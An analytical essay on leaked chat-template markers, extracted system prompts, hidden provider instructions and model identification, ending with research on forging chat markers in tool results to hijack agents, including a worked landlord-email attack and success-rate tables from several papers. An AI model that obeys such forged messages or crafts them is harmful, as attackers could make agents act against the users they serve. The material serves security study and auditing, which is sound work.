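An exact-match filter can miss a marker even when nobody has asked the model to spell it differently. *Experimenting with Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and system tokens* reports that Google's service sometimes failed to delete one of Gemini's numbered control strings. The page suggests the model may have written the string as several ordinary tokens. The text would look the same to a reader, but a filter that checks for a single token id would miss it.

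The same anonymous tester reports a more serious failure. The service stopped hiding text at string number 95, so the model's reasoning became visible if it started with that string. String number 97 ended a streamed reply, but caused a server error when the service sent the reply all at once.

Sending replies in pieces can also expose the format. A filter that checks each piece separately will miss a marker split across two pieces. A server may also send the text as the model writes it and look for tool calls only at the end, after the user has seen the markup.

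The GitHub user sjswerdloff proposed a repair for a server with this kind of fault in *fix: suppress tool call XML from streaming text content*. The server was leaving markup from Qwen and MiniMax models in the visible text alongside the correctly parsed tool call, which doubled the tokens used for each call. The repair holds text back until the filter can determine whether it belongs to a tool call.

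The model can also write the markup wrongly, and the parser may then fail to recognise a tool call and pass it on as part of the answer. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described strange text in the output of OpenAI's command-line coding tool in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* Another user replied with logs from 20 February 2026, in which GPT-5.3-Codex finished an answer in Japanese and then printed what looks like a request to run a command that gives the date.

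After a run of plus and hash signs, the stray text has the word "assistant", the name of a function, an Armenian word, a Chinese phrase about a lottery, the word "json" and the command itself. This order matches one of the layouts that Harmony allows: role, recipient, channel, data type and content. The Armenian word means "commentary", which is Harmony's channel for function calls, and the lottery phrase is where Harmony would have a reserved token. It seems that the model got parts of a Harmony-like header wrong and the parser treated it all as text. The log labels it as part of the final answer.

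The user who posted the logs saw the problem only in long conversations and had not seen it with the previous Codex model. Another developer reported that GPT-5.2-Chat printed a function's name instead of calling the function, and once repeated the name until the developer restarted the server. Some users blamed polluted training data. OpenAI's support account asked for more details but gave no cause in the thread.

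Such failures are common enough that other developers write code to handle them. *Codex Responses API adapter*, part of a third-party client, includes a search pattern for Harmony tool calls and a comment saying that this text "occasionally leaks" into the assistant's messages.

In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reports that Anthropic has similar checks. He read the compressed code of Claude Code and found that the program searches the model's visible text for the start of a leaked tool call. If it finds one, it reports the event and asks the model to try again. Anthropic probably wrote this check because the markup sometimes leaks. Ronacher also reconstructs Claude's tool-call format, based partly on markers that other people had extracted, but says he isn't entirely sure it is right.

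Malformed calls persist in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to calls for the editing tool in Pi, another coding program, although older Claude models did not. In one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Ronacher suggests that training may be the cause. Claude Code repairs many small mistakes and ignores unknown fields, so if Anthropic trains its models inside similar software, a slightly wrong call can still complete the task and earn a reward. Outsiders can't inspect the training to check this hypothesis. The failures stopped when Ronacher turned on strict mode, which he presumes keeps the model from choosing tokens that break the required structure.

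When markup appears in an application, it can be hard to tell which component failed. Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, have reported such markup several times. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, from about June 2026, commands appeared in the chat instead of running. Either the model or Cursor's parser could have caused this. *Claude can't interact with any tools* reports the same problem with models from Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, so the fault was more likely in Cursor. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, called the raw tags "not expected behavior".

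### What companies publish or ship

A company may publish a model closely related to one whose format it keeps private. Mistral's 8x22B tokenizer confirmed two strings from a closed Mistral model, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss template.

The version of the gpt-oss template that Carrigan edited also contains traces of OpenAI's own products. By default it identifies the model as ChatGPT. Its description of the Python tool includes the sentences "Internet access for this session is UNKNOWN. Depends on the cluster." These would make little sense to someone running the model on a laptop, so the text probably came from OpenAI's internal systems. The template is therefore useful evidence about those systems, though OpenAI may have changed other parts before release.

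Documentation can reveal the structure of a format without giving its tokens. In its API reference, OpenAI tells developers who use GPT-5.3-Codex and later models to keep a label on each assistant message, either "commentary" or "final_answer". Dropping the label can make the model perform worse, so the label presumably reaches the model in some form. The labels closely match two of Harmony's channels.

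Client code shows what an application sends to the service. *Peeking Into Claude Code* (2026) describes extracting the client's code from a compiled file and recording its requests as it ran. The client assembled the system prompt from sections that changed with the settings. It contained 30 tools, but a request recorded in non-interactive mode offered only 18. The client also passed reminders to the model in its own tags, written as ordinary text inside user messages and tool results.

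None of this shows the markers that Anthropic's server adds. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, the blogger georgesung ran Claude Code with GLM 4.7, another company's model, and logged the requests on a modified server. Claude Code still completed simple tasks, so its requests evidently don't depend on Claude's own token format.

Much more of the client became public on 31 March 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had shipped version 2.1.88 with a source map, which links compressed code to the original files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the map exposed nearly 2,000 files with more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic called it human error in packaging and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool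 Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports a similar exposure in 2025. But a client doesn't need the server's chat template, so even its full source code may not include one.

### Secret, or merely undocumented

Chat formats may never have been meant to be secret. OpenAI described ChatML publicly in 2023 and later published Harmony, and its early warning was about users inserting the markers, not about users learning them. Filtering markup out of responses is weak evidence that a service wants to hide its format, because the service needs to filter even when the format is public. Users don't want to read markup, and applications need tool calls in a form they can execute. Cursor's users treat visible markup as an ordinary bug, and one of them says in *Tool call tokens being shown in chat* that it is no more than an annoyance.

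There is better evidence that companies hide the text between the markers. Gemini's filter, for example, reportedly removed reasoning as well as markers. Anthropic withdrew the Claude Code package after the leak, although people had already copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic did this to protect the client's source code, so it is weak evidence that the company wants to hide its chat format.

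Some companies choose not to publish their formats, as OpenAI did when it stopped documenting changes to ChatML. They may want to hide them from attackers or competitors, or to change them without breaking other people's software, so it is safer to call most closed models' formats "undocumented" than "secret".

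## What a recovered format shows about a deployed system

Markers usually leak along with other text, which may include tool definitions, settings and standing instructions. Outsiders use this text to work out how a product operates, but some of their inferences are much safer than others. A tool definition is fairly direct evidence that the product has that tool, but what a model says about its maker is poor evidence of who made it.

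### Tools and how the model calls them

In May 2025, the blogger Breunig analysed a prompt that Ásgeir Thor Johnson had extracted from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The prompt had 16,739 words, compared with 2,218 in the ChatGPT prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly 80% of the Claude prompt concerned tools. It defined 14, and the description of the Google Drive search tool had more than 1,700 words.

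It seems safe to conclude that Claude had these tools and that Anthropic guided their use largely through written instructions. The comparison with ChatGPT is less conclusive, because OpenAI may teach its models more about tools in training, or the o4-mini prompt may come from a session with fewer tools switched on.

A tool's definition can also identify a supplier. The parameters of Claude's web search tool had the title "BraveSearchParams", which suggests that the searches went to Brave, a company with its own search engine. But the model doesn't need this title to make a search, so Anthropic could have changed suppliers and kept the old name.

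Anthropic publishes most of the system prompt for its Claude apps, but not the tool descriptions. Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, posted a copy of the Claude 4 prompt that included them. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared this copy with the published prompt and found that it began with the same material, which is a good reason to take the rest seriously. The search tool instructions were 6,471 tokens long and specified 2 to 20 tool calls for research questions.

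One of the leaked instructions listed the code libraries available in artifacts (small applications that Claude builds inside the chat) and wrongly ruled out all others. Willison had run artifacts that used Pyodide, which wasn't on the list, and had seen the service explicitly allow it. A tool description therefore shows what the company told the model about a tool, but the software may permit more or less than that.

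A list of tools can also be incomplete. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 for an exact copy of its tool descriptions and received a list of 23 named tools. But Anthropic's published prompt for that model (*System Prompts*, 2026) instructs Claude to search for tools that are "available but deferred" before it concludes that it lacks an ability. A deferred tool might not appear in the model's input until a search finds it.

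Even reading the client's code may not produce a full list of the tools. The request recorded in *Peeking Into Claude Code* included a web search tool that is missing from the list extracted from the code.

### Separate reasoning channels

The leaked Claude 4 text contained a setting for "interleaved" reasoning, which lets the model reason between tool calls as well as before them. It also gave a maximum reasoning length of 16,000. An example showed reasoning, function calls and function results in separate tags, and the instructions encouraged the model to write a reasoning block after each result.

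The tags would let the service separate the reasoning from the answer. The number is harder to interpret because the text doesn't show whether the service enforced it as a limit or only told the model about it. Another user's session could have had a different setting.

*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a short text that Tommy Hughes extracted from GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) in August 2025. The text lists the channels "analysis", "commentary" and "final", and requires one on every message. Harmony, which OpenAI published that same month, has the same three channels, so GPT-5 probably writes its reasoning and answers in a similar way.

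Hughes could have caused this result by using Harmony's terms in his request. The model could also have recalled the line from training instead of copying it from a prompt, though this would still suggest that OpenAI had trained it on a similar format.

Findings about GPT-5 in one deployment may not apply to another. *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, posted by the GitHub user Zei33, contains an unverified ChatGPT prompt from September 2025 that tells the model it is a chat model with no hidden chain of thought. The prompt may belong to a different model sold under the same name. A model given this instruction will probably deny having hidden reasoning whether or not it has any.

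### Instructions that the provider adds

A model used through an API may receive hidden text in addition to the developer's system prompt. Willison tested this with GPT-5 by asking for the current date, and it gave the right one. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French.

A model can't learn today's date in training, so either OpenAI or the command-line program that Willison used must have added it to the input. A developer can rule out the program by checking what it sends. The test is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI adds some text, but it shows only that the text includes the date.

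The evidence for the rest of the hidden prompt is weaker. The text that Hughes extracted set a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text, but he found similar wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. He also asked GPT-5 what its oververbosity setting was, and it answered about 3 out of 10. His question included the word "oververbosity" but not the number, so the answer gives the extracted text some support, though a model that describes itself as concise might give a low number even without such a setting.

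Willison presumed that this hidden layer outranks the developer's instructions, as OpenAI's instruction hierarchy would suggest. His French test doesn't establish this, because giving the date doesn't conflict with speaking French. The extracted text, however, includes an instruction to defer to developers and users on answer length. A better test would use a developer instruction that conflicts with a hidden one.

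According to Anthropic's *Tool use pricing and tokens*, the company adds a special system prompt to any API request that uses tools. The prompt took 395 tokens for Claude 3 Opus, 264 for Claude 3 Haiku and 159 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Developers paid for these tokens, so they could see the prompt's length without seeing its text.

An apparent attempt to hide a prompt may have a more ordinary cause. In July 2025, a user asked xAI's Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and the model replied that it couldn't show it. When the user asked whether its instructions forbade this, it answered yes. Sometimes it printed the beginning of the prompt and then stopped.

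In a note collected in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison first took this as a deliberate block, which would have been a change of policy for xAI. He then added that the web page might have failed to display the tags in the prompt. Another user had asked Grok to write the tags in a different form and received what looked like the prompt. But Willison pointed out that Grok 4 Heavy can search the web and might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt there. The model's "yes" doesn't show which explanation is right, since the user had suggested the answer.

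### Reminders during a session

Text can also enter the conversation after it has begun. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the official text of a prompt dated 9 November, lists six reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude, including "cyber_warning", "ethics_reminder" and "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic may send them when a classifier, a separate program that checks the conversation, detects certain kinds of content, or when another condition is met. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 lists the same six.

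So classifiers monitor conversations in the Claude apps, and their results can change the model's input. The reminders' names suggest some of the subjects the classifiers detect, but the prompt doesn't include the reminders' wording or any information about how sensitive the classifiers are. A name could also stay in the prompt after Anthropic stopped using that reminder.

Anthropic attaches the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, so here too the role label doesn't show who wrote the text. In the prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that users can add their own tags and attribute them to Anthropic.

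OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, adds text at the end of a turn. In April 2026, it gained a command that sets a goal and keeps the model working until the model judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found that the feature relied mainly on two prompts that Codex inserts automatically, one for continuing and one for the budget limit. Someone who extracted the system prompt at the start of a session would not see either of these prompts.

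### The chat product and the API

A leaked prompt doesn't necessarily govern the model everywhere, though people often discuss it as if it did. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the published chat prompts do not apply to the API. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was, it replied that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but didn't give a version, which the chat prompt would have supplied.

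This difference can help separate the effect of a prompt from the effect of training. The published prompt for Claude 3.7 included an instruction to number each letter when asked to count letters, which Anthropic removed for Claude 4. Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many Rs there are in "strawberry", both in the chat app and through the API, and it answered correctly both times. It also gave the same wrong answer in both places to an altered version of a familiar riddle. These are single trials, but they suggest that neither result depended on the chat prompt.

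Anthropic's published text doesn't cover everything in the chat product either. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 let the model end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the published Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned this tool, but the model could still describe detailed rules for it, including several attempts to redirect the user before a warning. According to the model's output, the rules came from separate blocks that the service adds depending on which features are switched on.

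Willison concluded that Anthropic had left important parts of the prompt unpublished. He is probably right, since Anthropic had left out tool descriptions before, and the rules differed from those in the Fable 5 prompt. But the explanation came from the model, which might have learned the rules in training. The conclusion would be stronger if several people got the same detailed wording in their own sessions.

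Missing blocks can also mislead people about when a policy began. The published Fable 5.1 prompt has a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The lawsuit may well explain the new section, but the leaked Claude 4 search instructions had already forbidden lyrics in any form in May 2025, so at least part of the policy was more than a year old.

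Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, draws a similar inference about customers from a leaked system prompt. The new prompt has a much longer definition of the financial details that Claude should treat as sensitive, with exceptions for rent, bills and savings goals. He takes this as a sign that people increasingly use Claude for financial tasks, often enough to cause problems. His guess is reasonable, but a privacy review or a few serious complaints could have led to the same change.

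### The model underneath

Recovered details can reveal that one company's product runs on another company's model. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model for its editor, without saying that it was built on another company's model. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* recounts that a developer named Fynn found the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in a response while debugging requests to Cursor's API. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning. A Moonshot employee also commented that the two models' tokenizers were similar, in posts that have since been deleted.

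The name was strong evidence because it was specific and nobody had asked the model for it, but it could still have been a leftover label from a test. The tokenizer evidence alone would not have ruled out the possibility that Cursor had trained a different model with Moonshot's tokenizer, just as Mistral's medium model shared a vocabulary with Llama 2.

Both companies settled the matter within days. Moonshot's Kimi account said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the model had started from an open-source base. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says that a later version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

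A user who knows the base model still doesn't know how the product behaves. Dataconomy quotes Robinson's estimate that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 went into the base. He said this was why Composer 2's test results were very different from Kimi's. The further training on top of the base may matter more to someone assessing security, since it could have changed how the model treats roles and tool results.

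Observers misidentified another model that month. A free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March with no named developer. In a Reuters test carried by LexisNexis, its answers described it as a Chinese model with training data ending in May 2025, the same date given by DeepSeek's chatbot. Many people concluded that DeepSeek was testing its next model. Xiaomi then announced that Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

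The token evidence was less specific than the matching date but more accurate. According to AlgeriaTech, users found that Hunter Alpha's vocabulary differed from those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and resembled those of Chinese models. This suggested a Chinese developer but did not identify Xiaomi. Two companies can easily stop collecting data in the same month, so the date match was less precise than it seemed. A former DeepSeek researcher also led the Xiaomi team, so some similarity between the models would have been unsurprising.

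Comparing token counts is a better test. If two services' counts for many different texts are the same or differ by a constant, the services probably use the same tokenizer. The constant may come from different markers or hidden instructions. Different models can share a tokenizer, so matching counts don't show that the services run the same model. Similar responses to attacks are weaker evidence that two models are related, because an attack can transfer between unrelated models.

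A model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it is, since some models name the wrong developer. The ChatGPT prompt that Zei33 posted instructs the model to identify itself as GPT-5, even if the user disagrees, and a company can give any model such an instruction.

The model answering the user may also change during a conversation. According to the Opus 5 prompt, a service may redirect a question from Claude Fable to Opus 5 for safety reasons. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. An outsider who tests Fable on a sensitive subject, such as cybersecurity, could therefore be measuring Opus 5.

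### What the format leaves open

A recovered marker doesn't show whether a user can insert a real one. Two services with the same template can handle a typed copy of the marker differently, and that difference is crucial for security.

The format also doesn't show which filters and permissions surround the model. If a prompt tells an assistant never to email strangers, the mail program may block such messages, or the instruction may be the only protection. A prompt may also contain no rule about malware because a filter outside the model already stops it. To find out which protections exist, an auditor has to attempt the action in a safe test account or inspect the software.

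Finally, the recovered text may be out of date. In the leaked prompts that Breunig compared, the one for Fable 5 suggested one search for a simple fact and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced these numbers with advice to use as many searches as the answer needs. An instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly" appeared in the Opus 4.6 prompt, was missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and returned in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Anthropic can also edit a prompt without releasing a new model, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in January 2026.

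Markers may change less often, since a model has to learn them in training. But a company can train a new version on a new format and keep the product's name, so last year's markers may no longer apply.

### Whether companies should disclose more

The main argument for disclosure is that hidden text affects answers that people rely on. Willison wants to know everything OpenAI feeds into GPT-5 through the API, and says he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew its contents. He also values Anthropic's published prompts as a manual for its products, and would like Anthropic to publish its tool descriptions too. If providers disclosed this text, a developer whose application started giving shorter answers could check whether a hidden setting had changed.

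Auditors have a similar interest. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line had never appeared in the prompts xAI published, so outsiders who relied on them would have missed it. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

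Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, had earlier defended openness, saying users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products, which overlooks xAI's publication of some of its own. In September, he noted that Anthropic still did not publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its tool for office work.

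Model providers have commercial reasons to keep prompts private. Breunig describes the leaked Claude prompt as full of small fixes for particular failures, apparently built up through use. A competitor could copy these fixes without first discovering the failures. A prompt may also reveal a supplier or an unreleased feature. Application developers have similar concerns, and Anthropic's documentation includes advice on reducing prompt leaks (Tech Dev Notes, 2026).

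Publishing these details carries a real security risk, because detailed rules help attackers look for gaps and the names of real reminders help them write convincing imitations. But secrecy offers limited protection when outsiders can extract so many prompts. Determined attackers may already have text that most users and developers don't have. Anthropic evidently considers some of the risk acceptable, because it publishes the names of its reminders with a warning about imitations.

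On balance, the case for publishing instructions is strong, provided that companies remove access keys and other real secrets. The case for publishing markers is different because a user learns little about an answer from the string that ends a message, though an auditor could use that string to test whether the service keeps typed text separate from real markers. Companies could allow this test without publishing the markers by giving auditors the format privately.

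## Forged messages built from known or guessed markers

An attacker can forge a message by typing markers that appear to end the current message and start a new one from a more trusted source. An auditor would therefore test whether a service separates typed text from real markers.

### How a tool result can pretend to end

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read an email from their landlord. The mail program returns the text, and the template marks it as a tool result, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. If an attacker wrote the email, the model may read a sequence like this:

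| What the model reads | Who wrote it | What it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Real marker | Template | Start of the tool result |
| A few sentences about rent | Attacker | The email |
| Imitation end marker | Attacker | End of the tool result |
| Imitation header | Attacker | Start of a message from the system or the user |
| An instruction to send a link to a colleague | Attacker | A request from someone the model should obey |
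| Imitation end marker | Attacker | End of that request |
| Real marker | Template | End of the latest message |

Everything between the two real markers is still a tool result, and the attack works only if the model fails to treat it as one. The attacker needs only a way to put text into something the agent will read, not access to the server or the user's request. Depending on the tokenizer, an imitation marker may reach the model as the real reserved token or as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues found that this difference matters a great deal for some models.

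The idea comes from research on jailbreaks. Jiang, Xu and colleagues pointed out in *ChatBug* (2025, first posted in 2024) that the model has to follow a chat template but the user does not. They got harmful answers from eight open and closed models by altering the template or by writing the start of the model's answer. *Virtual Context* (2024) describes inserting special tokens into a user's message so that the model mistakes part of it for its own output. The attacker in both papers is the user, whereas a forged message in a tool result comes from a third party and the user is usually the victim.

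### The same instruction with and without markers

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged markers add to an ordinary prompt injection. The plain-text version told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and then gave it the attacker's task. The forged version used the same words but put the command to ignore instructions in an imitation system message and the task in an imitation user message.

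The tests used two collections of simulated attacks. In InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, an agent reads a poisoned tool result and may then call the attacker's tool. In the 389 cases selected from AgentDojo, which involve Slack, travel booking and banking, the agent works through a user's task in several steps. An AgentDojo attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every step of the attacker's task.

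The tests covered nine models, six of them open-weight with public templates and three closed. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the open-weight models when the attacker used each model's own markers.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 17.5 | 54.8 |
| gpt-oss | 0.0 | 14.2 | 0.3 | 51.4 |
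| Llama-4 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 1.0 | 17.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| Grok-2 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| Average | 15.13 | 45.90 | 5.18 | 32.05 |

The paper's headline averages don't include the closed models. The effect also varies so much that an average is a poor guide to any one model. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text instruction but followed the forged one more than half the time, while Grok-2's results hardly changed. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 is less affected because its template has only a light separator between messages, but that doesn't explain why the attack's success rate against it tripled on AgentDojo.

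They also tried forging a whole conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote seven-turn dialogues in which a user explains why the attacker's task is necessary and the assistant agrees to do it. On InjecAgent, these dialogues succeeded 7.7% of the time on average as plain text and 52.3% with forged markers. On AgentDojo, the averages were 20.0% and 39.0%. The forged conversation didn't always work better than the short forged message. Against Kimi-K2 on AgentDojo, it succeeded 13.9% of the time, less than half as often.

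An attacker can forge other parts of the format too. Adding a fake reasoning block, in which the model seems to have agreed already, raised the attack's success rate against GLM-4.5 on InjecAgent from 57.3% to 69.3%. A fake tool call raised it to 72.2%. On AgentDojo, both additions slightly lowered the success rate against gpt-oss.

Forged messages often disrupted the user's own task as well. In AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of user tasks under the plain-text attack and 35.0% under the forged-message attack. A user might notice the disruption, though perhaps only after the agent had carried out the attacker's task.

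Because the words stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that the markers made the attack stronger. But the plain-text version was a weak attack. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same plain wording succeeded only 4.38% of the time on average across eight models in AgentDojo. A politer message, which claimed to come from the user and promised a return to the original task afterwards, succeeded 39.86% of the time. It was wrapped in a made-up tag but didn't imitate any chat template. Chang and colleagues' attack averaged 38.46% in the same tests. Forged markers can therefore make a crude instruction more effective, but an attacker may do about as well by writing a better instruction.

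### Whether the attacker needs the exact format

Keeping the format private would protect closed models if forging a message required the exact markers. Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view of chatbots in *MetaBreak*, arguing that injecting special tokens directly into a chatbot based on a closed model is infeasible because the company hasn't published the template. They make an exception for APIs, where an attacker can influence how the markers are arranged without knowing what they are.

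Chang and colleagues tested this by taking markers from open-weight models and using them against three closed models. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Markers borrowed from | GPT-4o, InjecAgent | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Grok-3, InjecAgent | Grok-3, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Pro, InjecAgent | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
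| Qwen-3 | 31.7 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 33.2 | 27.4 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss | 23.6 | 40.1 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 22.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama-4 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 19.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 19.0 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok-2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 37.0 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 50.9 | 30.3 | 20.2 | 10.3 |

For each closed model, at least one borrowed template made the attack much more effective on InjecAgent. Qwen-3's markers raised the success rate from 9.6% to 31.7% against GPT-4o and from 1.4% to 27.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma-3's markers raised it from 2.3% to 50.9% against Grok-3. An attacker can therefore benefit from forging messages without knowing a closed model's format.

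A bad guess can make the attack weaker than plain text. Four of the seven templates lowered success against GPT-4o on InjecAgent, and five lowered it against Gemini on AgentDojo. The other two raised success against Gemini by about two points, which could be chance. Unfamiliar markers may make a message look suspicious or make it harder to follow.

These results undermine the idea that an unpublished format is enough to prevent forged messages. They don't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose claim is about getting special tokens into a chatbot. Chang and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter and don't show that any closed model received a real reserved token, so the borrowed markers may have worked as ordinary text.

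The three closed models are also old by now. Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection in general. In *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker succeeded in 53.3% of its AgentDojo tests on GPT-5.1. But the attacker devised its own tactics, so this figure doesn't measure how well forged markers work.

The right format can matter a lot when attacking open-weight models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed injected instructions 57.2% of the time when they used its own markers, but at most 0.3% of the time when they used another model's. Llama-4 followed plain-text instructions 50.1% of the time, and every template borrowed from another model lowered that rate to between 14.0% and 40.5%.

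An attacker who can't identify the model can include several formats at once. Chang and colleagues joined the markers of six models in random order and tested the mixture on Qwen-3, gpt-oss and Llama-4 in AgentDojo. It worked better than plain text on all three, and its results varied less than those of a single template chosen at random. But the mixture always included the target's own markers. The test therefore shows that the attack can work when the right markers are mixed with wrong ones, but not what happens when the right markers are missing, as they may be with a closed model.

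Forged markers can also work when they contain small mistakes. When the researchers randomly deleted, replaced or inserted characters at a rate of 10%, the attacks on these three models still succeeded more often than plain text, so filters that look for exact strings can miss them. Replacing the characters with look-alikes from other alphabets did much more damage, cutting the success rate from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on gpt-oss, the same as with plain text. To a person, the look-alike markers would seem closer to the originals than markers with missing characters, so visual resemblance is a poor predictor of which forgeries will work.

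### What a successful guess says about a hidden format

Chang and colleagues think that attacks with borrowed markers can reveal something about the target's own template, because the attacks generally worked better when the borrowed template was more similar to the target's. To measure similarity, they joined each model's role markers into one string, used smaller models from the Qwen-3, gpt-oss and Llama-4 families to turn the strings into lists of numbers, and compared the lists. Against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo, attacks with Kimi-K2's markers (the most similar) succeeded 47.0% of the time, and attacks with Grok-2's (the least similar) succeeded 19.2% of the time.

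One reason is that Kimi-K2 and Qwen-3 use the same end marker, as their published templates show, so an attacker who borrows one model's template to attack the other is using part of the real format. A similar overlap could explain the results on GPT-4o. The three templates that worked well against it on both benchmarks were gpt-oss's, which is OpenAI's own Harmony; Qwen-3's, which uses the markers of OpenAI's older ChatML; and Kimi-K2's, which shares one of those ChatML markers.

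From such results, Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models have templates similar to those of popular open-weight ones. This is plausible, but their table gives reasons to doubt it. If success measured similarity, Grok-3's template would be closest to Gemma-3's on InjecAgent but to Grok-2's on AgentDojo. Qwen-3's markers worked well against Gemini on one benchmark and made almost no difference on the other. Gemini's template presumably didn't change between the two, so something else about the tests must affect the outcome.

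A model can also recognise a format it doesn't use. It may have learned from examples of ChatML in its training text that what follows a header comes from a particular speaker, even if its developer uses different markers. Models may also infer the speaker from the style of the text, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes.

Forged markers may only need to look like tags. Deng and colleagues altered forged templates on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B and measured how likely the model was to begin the attacker's tool call. The probability was 100% with the original markers, 46.29% when they wrote the angle brackets as HTML codes, and 0.05% when they removed the brackets. They had selected cases in which the forged template worked and plain text failed, so these figures don't show how often the attack works in general. The drop suggests that this model relies heavily on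 the shape of a tag. GLM-4.5 ignored almost every borrowed template, so it evidently doesn't accept just any tag.

As a control, an outsider trying to learn about a hidden format could repeat these experiments with invented markers of the same shape and length as the borrowed ones. If the invented markers work equally well, the attack reveals nothing about the template. If only the borrowed ones work, the model has at least encountered that format, though perhaps only in its training text.

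### Searching for a format, and the test of 942 agents

An attacker can search for a template that works instead of borrowing one. Deng and colleagues collected 78 public templates, had language models rewrite them into 3,833 variants, and altered individual characters to produce more than 20,000. They trained a small model to represent each template as a short list of numbers and to turn such lists back into templates. A search program then used the results so far to choose the next list to try.

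A less demanding version of the search tests whether a template can fool the target model without asking it to do anything dangerous. The researchers tell the model to number its replies, and it labels the first one "Round 1". They then give it a document containing a forged exchange in which the model appears to have already written "Round 2". If it labels its next reply "Round 3" rather than the correct "Round 2", it has treated the forged exchange as part of the conversation.

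On AgentDojo, templates found by the full search succeeded 79.76% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 54.09% for static templates from related open-weight models. Deng and colleagues describe the 79.76% in their introduction as a result for seven closed models, but their detailed figures show that it also includes DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. The seven closed models alone average about 78%.

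On Gemini 3 Flash, the search achieved a success rate of 90.69%, compared with 3.50% for the politer plain-text message. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 38.77% and 36.52%, so forged templates added almost nothing. The search used feedback from the target and about 184 million tokens for one of AgentDojo's four settings. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can make a great many attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that strict limits on requests could hinder the search.

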